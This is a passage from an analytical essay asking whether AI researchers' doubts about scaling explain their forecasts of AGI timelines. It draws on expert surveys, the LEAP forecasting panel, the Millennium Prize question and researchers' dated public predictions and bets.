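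These groups differ in more than theory. People choose to attend a conference on human-level AI partly because they think it is achievable in a useful amount of time. Someone who expected it in 200 years would probably work on something else. In that case the forecast leads to the choice of conference, and any theory the attendees share may accompany their forecasts without causing them. Attendees also have careers invested in the goal and spend time with others who do. Højer and colleagues found a related pattern among their respondents. The 16% who saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research were more likely to consider current systems intelligent.

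All of these influences make AGI specialists' forecasts earlier. Theory therefore probably explains only part of the difference between conferences, unless the groups also differed in some way that had the opposite effect.

### Surveys that asked about doubt

Other surveys measured doubt about scaling more directly but didn't ask for dates. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This question was better than the very strongly worded one in the 2022 survey of language researchers, but it was still about whether scaling is enough. The 76% could include people who expect someone to find the missing idea next year and people who think AGI is a century away.

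Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to asking about both scaling and dates. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, most of them recruited from among NeurIPS authors, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the respondents, 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

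| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

These figures support the theory only weakly. Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were the least inclined to call AGI distant, but there were very few of them. Every average Field gives for the group is a multiple of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so it looks as if only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The pattern reverses between the other two groups. People in industry had slightly less faith in existing paradigms than academics did, yet were slightly less inclined to call AGI too far away.

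The second statement is also a poor measure of a forecast because it combines a date with an opinion about what deserves attention. Someone who expects AGI in 40 years could reasonably agree or disagree with it. Field reports "timelines", but these record when people think we should build AGI. Field's analysis focuses on five statements with especially strong correlations, and neither of the two in the table is among them.

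If academics and people in industry have nearly the same opinion of existing methods, as these results suggest, we can learn very little about the effect of that opinion by comparing the two groups' dates in Zhang and colleagues' survey. But Field's survey seems to have included only 14 people from industry and came several years after Zhang's, so the two groups may have differed more in 2019.

One of Field's respondents, asked about misconceptions of catastrophic risk, wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The respondent clearly expressed doubts about scaling but gave no forecast.

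### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would reach HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and others, chosen at random, when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the two targets sound nearly the same because an occupation is made up of tasks.

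The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have contained about the same proportion of people who doubted scaling, and their theories can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations. People who got the question about occupations first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have started thinking about physical work or how quickly employers would adopt machines. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

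The way people gave their answers mattered as well. Those who named a year for each of three probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for three set years put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in 2019. (They describe the first kind of answer as 57% shorter, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale, where it means about 43%.)

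The forecast also depends on how the survey is analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and used the median respondent's probability for each year where Grace and colleagues had used the average. This analysis of the same 2023 survey gives a 50% chance by 2073.

| What differs | Effect on the date for a 50% chance |
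|---|---|
| Asking about all occupations, compared with all tasks (Grace and colleagues) | 69 years later |
| Asking for probabilities, compared with years (Grace and colleagues) | 17 years later |
| Asking in 2023, compared with 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | 13 years earlier |
| A first degree in Asia, compared with elsewhere (Grace and colleagues) | 11 years earlier |
| Most-cited authors, compared with AGI researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | 10 years later |
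| Philosophers and theorists, compared with AGI researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | 8 years later |

Researchers' theoretical beliefs may still affect their forecasts, even though the wording of the question matters so much. When a survey assigns wordings at random, the differences in wording add noise to everyone's answers without making doubters look slower or faster than believers. The wording effects do suggest that most researchers have no firm date in mind, and that their beliefs about neural networks don't lead them to a particular decade.

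Measuring the gap in years can also mislead. Suppose doubters always expect to wait 20% longer than believers. If believers expected to wait 24 years for tasks and 93 years for occupations, as in the 2023 averages, doubters' dates would be about 5 years later for tasks and 19 years later for occupations. The belief would have the same proportional effect on both forecasts but would seem far more important for occupations.

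Forecasters disagree widely, and their theoretical beliefs might explain some of that disagreement. Adamczewski reports that people who answered the HLMI question by naming years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. About 15% of them said 7 years or less, and about 15% said 50 years or more. They all saw the same wording, so wording can't account for the range. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions about timing.

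A modest correlation could mean a sizeable difference in dates. Suppose a survey found a correlation of 0.3, similar to some in the 2022 survey of language researchers, between doubting scaling and the logarithm of the expected wait. If 80% of respondents doubted scaling, and expected waits varied as much as those in Adamczewski's figures, doubters would expect to wait about twice as long as believers.

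A survey as large as the 2023 one would easily have found an effect like that. With 289 answers, Zhang and colleagues could reliably have detected a difference between two groups only if one expected to wait about 60% longer than the other. With 1,714 answers and a similar spread of opinion, the threshold falls to roughly 20%. If the 2023 survey had also asked whether existing methods would be enough, the responses could have largely answered this section's question.

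The existing data offer one hint about whether the field divides into two camps with very different dates. Adamczewski found that respondents were polarised about the automation of occupations. For 2080 and 2100, many gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%. Answers about HLMI, which came from a random sample of the same population, showed no such strong division at any date. Different readings of the question about occupations would therefore explain the polarisation better than different theories of intelligence. Perhaps some respondents included adoption by employers and others didn't. Theory could still have a smaller effect, since two groups whose answers overlap heavily look like a single group.

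### Dates moved while doubts remained

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. The wider recruitment in 2023 probably doesn't explain the change, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that survey held similar views to the other respondents.

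Most researchers seem to have kept doubting that existing methods were enough, even after forecast dates had moved a long way. Few language researchers accepted the strong claim for scaling in 2022, and in 2025 three-quarters of the AAAI panel's respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't tell whether doubt held steady. It might have fallen from 90% to 76% among the AAAI panel's respondents, for example.

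The formula from the first section shows how both things can be true. For a doubter who gives existing methods a 20% chance of being enough, the overall forecast is 0.2 × a + 0.8 × b. It rises by 10 percentage points if either a, the chance that existing methods deliver in time if they are enough, rises by 0.5, or b, the chance that new ideas arrive in time, rises by only 0.125. A doubter's date therefore depends mostly on how quickly they expect other people to find what is missing. Seeing money and talent pour into AI after ChatGPT could have changed that expectation without changing anyone's mind about scaling.

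Other explanations fit the data equally well. Believers may have moved their forecasts much earlier while doubters barely changed theirs, which would bring the average date forward without changing the proportion of doubters. Or people may have become more confident in the methods of 2023 but doubted a different set of "current approaches" in 2025. Researchers would need to survey the same people twice to tell these explanations apart.

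Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had taken the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. Neither survey included a question about scaling, and both came before GPT-3, so they can't show who changed their mind when large language models began to work well.

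Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less in 2023 than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so we should expect smaller changes in years, but the change was also smaller as a proportion of the wait. ChatGPT may have changed people's ideas about the route to general intelligence more than their judgement of specific problems, or people may revise distant dates more easily.

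The period before 2022 is harder to reconcile with the idea that researchers were following the evidence closely. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only one year earlier, and the date for a 10% chance moved four years later. People who believed that larger language models wouldn't lead to much would have had a reason to ignore GPT-3, as would people who worked on something else and hadn't tried it. We can't tell these groups apart from dates alone, but we might from written explanations, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now collects from experts along with their probabilities.

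## What reasons do fast and slow forecasters give?

People who forecast slow AI progress often write that today's kind of model can't do what the question describes, while people who forecast fast progress often write that improved versions will. The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. LEAP comes closest so far to the ideal test in the first section, because the same person gives both a dated forecast and a reason for it. But slow forecasters also gave many reasons unrelated to scaling, and the published analyses don't count how many people gave each reason.

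### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three survey waves. Each wave has five or six questions. A new one goes out about once a month, and the series should last at least three years. By autumn 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one wave: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics.

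Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, under a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Respondents also write a rationale for their forecast on each question, and experts' rationales averaged 92 words.

The panel isn't a random sample. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed. They couldn't do the same for views on scaling, because they didn't know what the people who declined thought about scaling.

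Disagreement between experts makes up roughly half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, but their professions explain very little of it. Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions in pairs on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. If theories about language and learning lead people to forecast slower progress, we might expect computer scientists, who know those theories best, to differ from economists. But the groups are small enough to hide moderate differences, and economists may doubt language models as often as computer scientists do.

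### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By August 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, 277 LEAP experts forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another.

| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts gave at most | Median expert | Highest quarter gave at least | Highest tenth gave at least |
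|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), most high forecasters thought that incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially alongside human mathematicians and proof-checking software such as Lean. Low forecasters frequently argued that language models fundamentally could not do it. Some called for "entirely new architectures", and several mentioned systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. One mathematician wrote that current models could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work "at all".

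One respondent explained each step from a theory to a date. The respondent argued that if the problems all need insights that are absent from the training data, language models can't solve them and someone will have to develop a new paradigm. That would take time, but the respondent expected a longer delay before the people "now riding the wave of machine learning" accepted that alternatives were worth pursuing. In the first section's formula, this forecaster has a low p (existing methods probably won't suffice) and a low b (new ideas probably won't arrive in time), which is the combination that the explanation under test requires. The low b comes mostly from the respondent's view of other researchers, which a theory of intelligence couldn't have supplied.

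Forecasters who gave low probabilities cited several other reasons. Many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Some read "substantially assist" narrowly, and one saw little commercial incentive to build AI for such problems. Another gave at most a 60% chance that anyone could solve any of the conjectures, which would limit the forecast of even someone who fully believed in scaling.

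The reason high forecasters gave most often was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rather than a theory. He had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this statement influenced him more than anything else. He gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. He had expected other people to give the statement more weight, and he suggests that some may never have seen it. Two people with the same theory could therefore have given quite different forecasts because only one of them had seen the statement.

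Many low forecasters also cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, which set three conditions that must be met before Clay will consider a solution. As Mayland explains them, the solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Someone would therefore have had to publish a proof by the end of 2025 for it to qualify by the end of 2027, which is why Mayland gave only 2%.

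The median expert gave 10% for 2027, so most experts probably weren't applying the rule strictly. The rule may explain why the lowest quarter of forecasts were 3% or less. It matters much less for 2040, because two years is a small part of a fifteen-year wait. Yet experts disagreed most about 2040, with the middle half of forecasts covering 51 percentage points, compared with 17 for 2027. Doubts about language models could account for much of the wider range, but so could different views of how hard the problems are.

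### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

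The proof is strong evidence against the claim that language models could not contribute to such a problem. It came from a mathematician working with a language model and Lean, which is very close to what high forecasters had described. A doubter could reply that the deep insight was Alpöge's. He did contribute substantially by guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A doubter could also say that the Claude of late 2026 no longer belongs to the 2025 paradigm, which again raises the question of what counts as an existing method.

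High forecasters mostly expected a longer wait too. Nine-tenths of experts gave a probability below 45% for the end of 2027, so the error extended beyond people who thought language models were the wrong tool. Clay's rules may have lowered some of these forecasts. The reason high forecasters gave most often also concerned a different company, DeepMind, and a different problem. The press had identified DeepMind's target as the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also lists an announced solution to that problem, which mathematicians were still checking in late November.

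It isn't clear how LEAP will score the forecasts. Its criteria require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI assisted them substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have existed without AI. The criteria don't mention Clay's prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that Clay won't award the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

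If the Forecasting Research Institute accepts an earlier statement from Clay that the problem is solved, the answer for 2027 could be yes. If it waits for Clay's formal process, as Mayland assumed it would, a proof announced in November 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the answer would be no for 2027 but could still be yes for 2030.

Under the squared penalty from the first section, the median expert's 10% for 2027 would receive a penalty of 0.81 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no. Someone who gave 3% because language models "can't do" creative mathematics could still score very well for 2027 even if a language model had helped with the proof. To learn anything about theory from these scores, we would have to separate the date of the proof from the date of Clay's decision.

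### The dispute over new architectures

In LEAP's first wave, the researchers asked experts to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. They grouped the answers into seven limitations, and in the second wave experts forecast what share of the panel would call each one serious at the end of 2030. A higher number means a more sceptical forecast of AI progress.

| Limitation | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
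|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (such as knowing what one doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same disagreement across these forecasts. One optimist wrote that reasoning, memory and embodiment could all improve with "more computing power, more parameters, and more data". Pessimists often saw the limitations as linked and thought solving them would take new architectures. Many thought generalisation in particular was a problem with the underlying design.

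In late 2025, the median expert expected that within about five years only 30% of the panel would still consider shallow reasoning a serious problem. Many researchers had supposedly thought that scaling could not produce reasoning. Optimists cited recent progress in models that use more computing power to work through an answer. Respondents had stronger doubts about metacognition, and one wrote, "Serious fundamental advances are needed."

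Another respondent expected AI to become superhuman in formal areas such as mathematics and code, but thought robust reasoning about the "messy open world" would probably need new architectures. This respondent might therefore have given a high forecast on the Millennium Prize question despite doubting existing methods. Sorting people into doubters and believers would obscure this distinction between formal and open-world reasoning.

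The reasons for pessimism about embodiment were of a different kind. A roboticist on the panel called AI for robots "severely data restricted", and others said that collecting enough data in real settings was hard. A shortage of data is a practical obstacle to scaling, and someone could cite it while still believing that enough data would solve the problem.

Low forecasters on other questions gave a similar mixture of reasons:

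| What experts forecast | Low forecasters' doubts about methods | Some of their other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | More computing power when answering won't overcome limits of the architecture | The fastest progress is already over |
| General speed of AI progress to 2030 | Faster progress needs a paradigm shift, which is unlikely soon | Energy, computing costs and shortages of good data |
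| Share of scientific papers that engage with AI | AI needs a new architecture to help with all parts of research | Abstracts may not mention AI, and older researchers may resist it |
| AI's share of US electricity use | Scaling may soon reach its limits | More efficient chips, slow construction and doubtful profits |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales | None prominent | Trials and approval take about ten years |
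| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | None prominent | Companies have overpromised, and each city needs separate work |

Forecasters raise doubts about methods mostly when the forecast depends on what AI systems can do. Forecasts about drug sales or taxis depend more on regulators, factories and customers, so a person's theory of intelligence affects them less. On the general speed of progress, some slow forecasters again combined a low p with a low b, saying that AI needed a paradigm shift and that one was unlikely in the near term.

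### Forecasting what the panel will say

The question about the general speed of progress is flawed because it asked respondents to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for what had happened. In this scenario, AI systems can outperform any freelance software engineer and shorten years of research to months or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the estimates as the probability of the scenario itself, and its headline result is that the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030.

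Critics objected that these are different quantities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even someone who reasoned perfectly would give a different number for each. Suppose two experts both think that 70% of the panel will choose "rapid" if rapid progress occurs and 10% will choose it if it doesn't. The expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would expect a share of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 16%, and the one who gives it a 50% chance would expect 40%. Their answers would differ by 24 points, although their probabilities of rapid progress differ by 40.

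According to the same critique, the LEAP team corrected the wording of its report and explained why it wanted questions it could later score. It maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. That seems fair for most of them, since the Millennium Prize and FrontierMath questions concern outcomes that don't depend on the panel. The critique recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and using separate questions for scoring.

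The flaw matters more when we want to know how theory affects forecasts. Someone who thinks language models have reached a dead end still has to guess how many colleagues will agree, and such guesses can be wrong by a lot. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, respondents overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling by 30 percentage points. The question about cognitive limitations also depends on guesses about colleagues, although the Forecasting Research Institute correctly reports those answers as shares of the panel.

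### How far to trust the written reasons

Murphy and colleagues compare the themes in high and low forecasters' rationales, using words such as "most", "many" and "frequently" without giving counts. The lowest quarter of experts on the Millennium Prize question contains about 69 people. "Frequently" could mean that 50 of them doubted the language-model paradigm, in which case this doubt would be the usual reason for a slow forecast, or that only 20 did, in which case most of the slowest forecasters gave only other reasons.

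To tell whether these doubts shaped forecasts, we would need to know how many low forecasters had them and how many people had the same doubts but forecast fast progress anyway, perhaps because they expected new ideas soon. Judging by the published summaries, doubts were probably more common among low forecasters, but someone writing 92 words may mention only the one or two considerations that come to mind first.

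People's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced their forecasts. A respondent could start with a hunch and then look for an argument to support it. The survey suggested at least one argument, because respondents could read in the background to the Millennium Prize question that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. In the first wave, the organisers offered ten $200 prizes for the best rationales and told respondents they were likely to win by naming an important limitation that few others mentioned. The prizes were a good way to collect ideas, but they rewarded people for an original reason even if a more ordinary one determined their forecast.

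A better test would vary the supposed reason and check whether the forecast changed. For example, half the panel could forecast when mathematicians will accept an AI-assisted proof, and the other half when Clay will formally recognise one. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how much the two-year rule affected them. To measure the effect of theory, the researchers could ask for a and b separately, as in the ideal test.

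Murphy and colleagues plan some experiments with wording, but they don't describe one like this. They also plan to look for "schools of thought", groups of people with similar forecasts across many questions, and to study the rationales within each group. If one school consisted mainly of people who think AI needs new architectures, that would be better evidence than the present summaries, but it wouldn't show whether they held that belief before they made their forecasts.

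### The 2026 forecasts

In April and May 2026, LEAP's eighth wave included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This was the closest the series had come to asking directly whether missing ideas will hold AI back. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates experts gave for AGI but not their answers to this question. If the institute matched each expert's answer to their date, we could see whether people who see the architecture as an obstacle give later dates than people who cite energy or regulation.

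For this wave, AGI meant a commercial system that can beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

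The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Combining the medians gives a rough overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. In the earlier wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, so experts evidently thought AI would be able to do this kind of mathematics long before it could do most office work.

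LEAP also repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. These experts' rationales might eventually show whether those who raised their forecasts had given up a doubt about language models or had seen more progress.

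One forecast in the eighth wave was for the best result by the end of 2026 on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was about 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

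## What do researchers' dated public predictions show?

Some well-known researchers have made dated public predictions, and the record is mixed for both doubters of scaling and believers in it. Prominent doubters have been right in several near-term predictions, some believers also forecast slow progress, and many of the best-known predictions can't be checked until 2027 or later. There are also too few examples to measure how closely doubt and slow forecasts go together, and people tend to repeat the most memorable ones.

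### Predictions that have come due

In May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that seven years might well not be enough. He also guaranteed, correctly, that in 2022 or 2023 Tesla wouldn't ship Level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere without a person's help.

In 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He said AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year and that software breakthroughs were adding to the effect. Marcus rejected the date in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the bet against it to $10 million. Musk didn't respond, and 2025 ended without such a system. Musk then made a similar prediction for the end of 2027, as Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk is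 on a prediction rampage*.

Marcus was right both times he rejected a very early date for AGI, but so was anyone who expected AGI in 2030. Being right about this doesn't show whether a forecaster's own date is too late.

Marcus did worse on mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in the subject. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

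Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, has the longest record of dated public predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He doubted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would remain the dominant approach in AI for long, and he expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that its era was over.

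Many of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes sooner, so it directly tests whether he expected too little progress but can't show that he expected too much. For example, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expects to mark them as "not wrong".

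Brooks's predictions about robots have held up well. He said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks, so he marked the prediction correct 18 months early. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged his 2018 list as a whole a little too optimistic.

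Brooks's dates were also close for the prediction most related to language models, even though he doubted deep learning and made the forecast more than two years before GPT-3. He described a conversational agent that "carries long term context, and does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though it is debatable how well the early chatbots fit his description.

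Brooks expected driverless taxis much later than they arrived. He predicted that no major US city would have a service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area" before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already runs services that passengers use much as they would use Uber. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because remote staff sometimes advise Waymo's cars and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

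That is a fair description of how Waymo works, but Brooks doesn't consistently exclude services with remote help. He agreed to count them for his prediction that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He still expects that prediction to be right, because Waymo operated in only five major cities in 2025. If he also counted them for his 2032 prediction, it would be wrong by several years.

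Brooks explains that he based his dates on how fast research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change usually move. He had watched the field for 42 years when he made his predictions. He may therefore have predicted slow progress more because of that experience than because of any belief about what neural networks can learn.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, expected progress to continue but underestimated its speed. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), extra computing power when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. As a member of LEAP that August, he forecast that the best AI score on the FrontierMath test would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He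 had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd says he made these errors partly because he wasn't sure that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. None of the reasons he gives is doubt that existing methods could work, so in the first section's formula, these mistakes lower a, the chance that sufficient methods deliver in time, but don't change p.

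### Predictions still open

Marcus's letter to Musk also listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and accurately explain the plot, characters and motivations;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen";
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language;
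- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three. He offered to bet $100,000, and within days others had raised the total to $500,000 (Fortune, 2022). Musk didn't take the bet.

The letter also gives the clearest example of a theory leading to a slow forecast. Marcus thought AGI would need many techniques besides deep learning, and he doubted that seven years was long enough to invent any that didn't yet exist and put them into production. His p and his b (the chance that new ideas arrive in time) were therefore low. But he also relied on experience, writing that he had used the same chart of AI's strengths and weaknesses for about five years and that the situation had "scarcely changed".

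He ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those needing the most expertise. Some of the later tasks have proved easier for AI than earlier ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes as machine-verified, shows that AI can help make a very demanding argument checkable. That doesn't settle the fifth task, which covers arbitrary published proofs. Cooking looks much further away. By mid-2026, Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could even navigate almost any ordinary, cluttered home.

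Several words in the list will make it hard to score. Even good human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The organiser of Mantic's prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* considered "bug-free" untestable and used a weaker standard. Traders gave AI an 80% chance of meeting it. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage three tasks. That makes sense as a test of general intelligence, but it tightened the terms two years after he offered the bet.

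Marcus did find an opponent for a later bet, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The two men left out cooking and other physical tasks, kept films, novels, code and proofs from the earlier list, and added legal briefs, short biographies and unfamiliar video games. The last three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement".

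Brundage can therefore lose only two tasks and still win, so AI must achieve at least one of those last three. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't count as a discovery under these terms, because a mathematician guided the work. The proof task is also hard, although the men made it easier after a mathematician raised concerns. To pass, AI must convert all 20 papers, using only results that are already in formal libraries or easy to trace back to them. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers, with independent failures, would have only a 36% chance of a perfect score (0.95 to the power of 20).

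Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI fails to manage eight tasks, and Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it succeeds. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if AI's chance of success is above about 91% (20 ÷ 22), and it favors Marcus if the chance is lower. The terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, so expecting slow progress is only one possible reason for him to take the bet.

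Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected Marcus to win one of his two challenges and lose the other. They gave him an 83% chance of winning his later bet, against Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). They also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of the five tasks on his original 2022 list before 2030. Whether Marcus seems to have underestimated AI progress therefore depends on which challenge is used to judge him.

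Other open predictions come from people who expected a lot from growing computing power. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. For more than a decade, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much later date. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, was around 2050. She assumed that methods similar to existing ones could work with enough computing power, but thought the amount needed might be enormous. In 2022 she moved her median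 date to around 2040.

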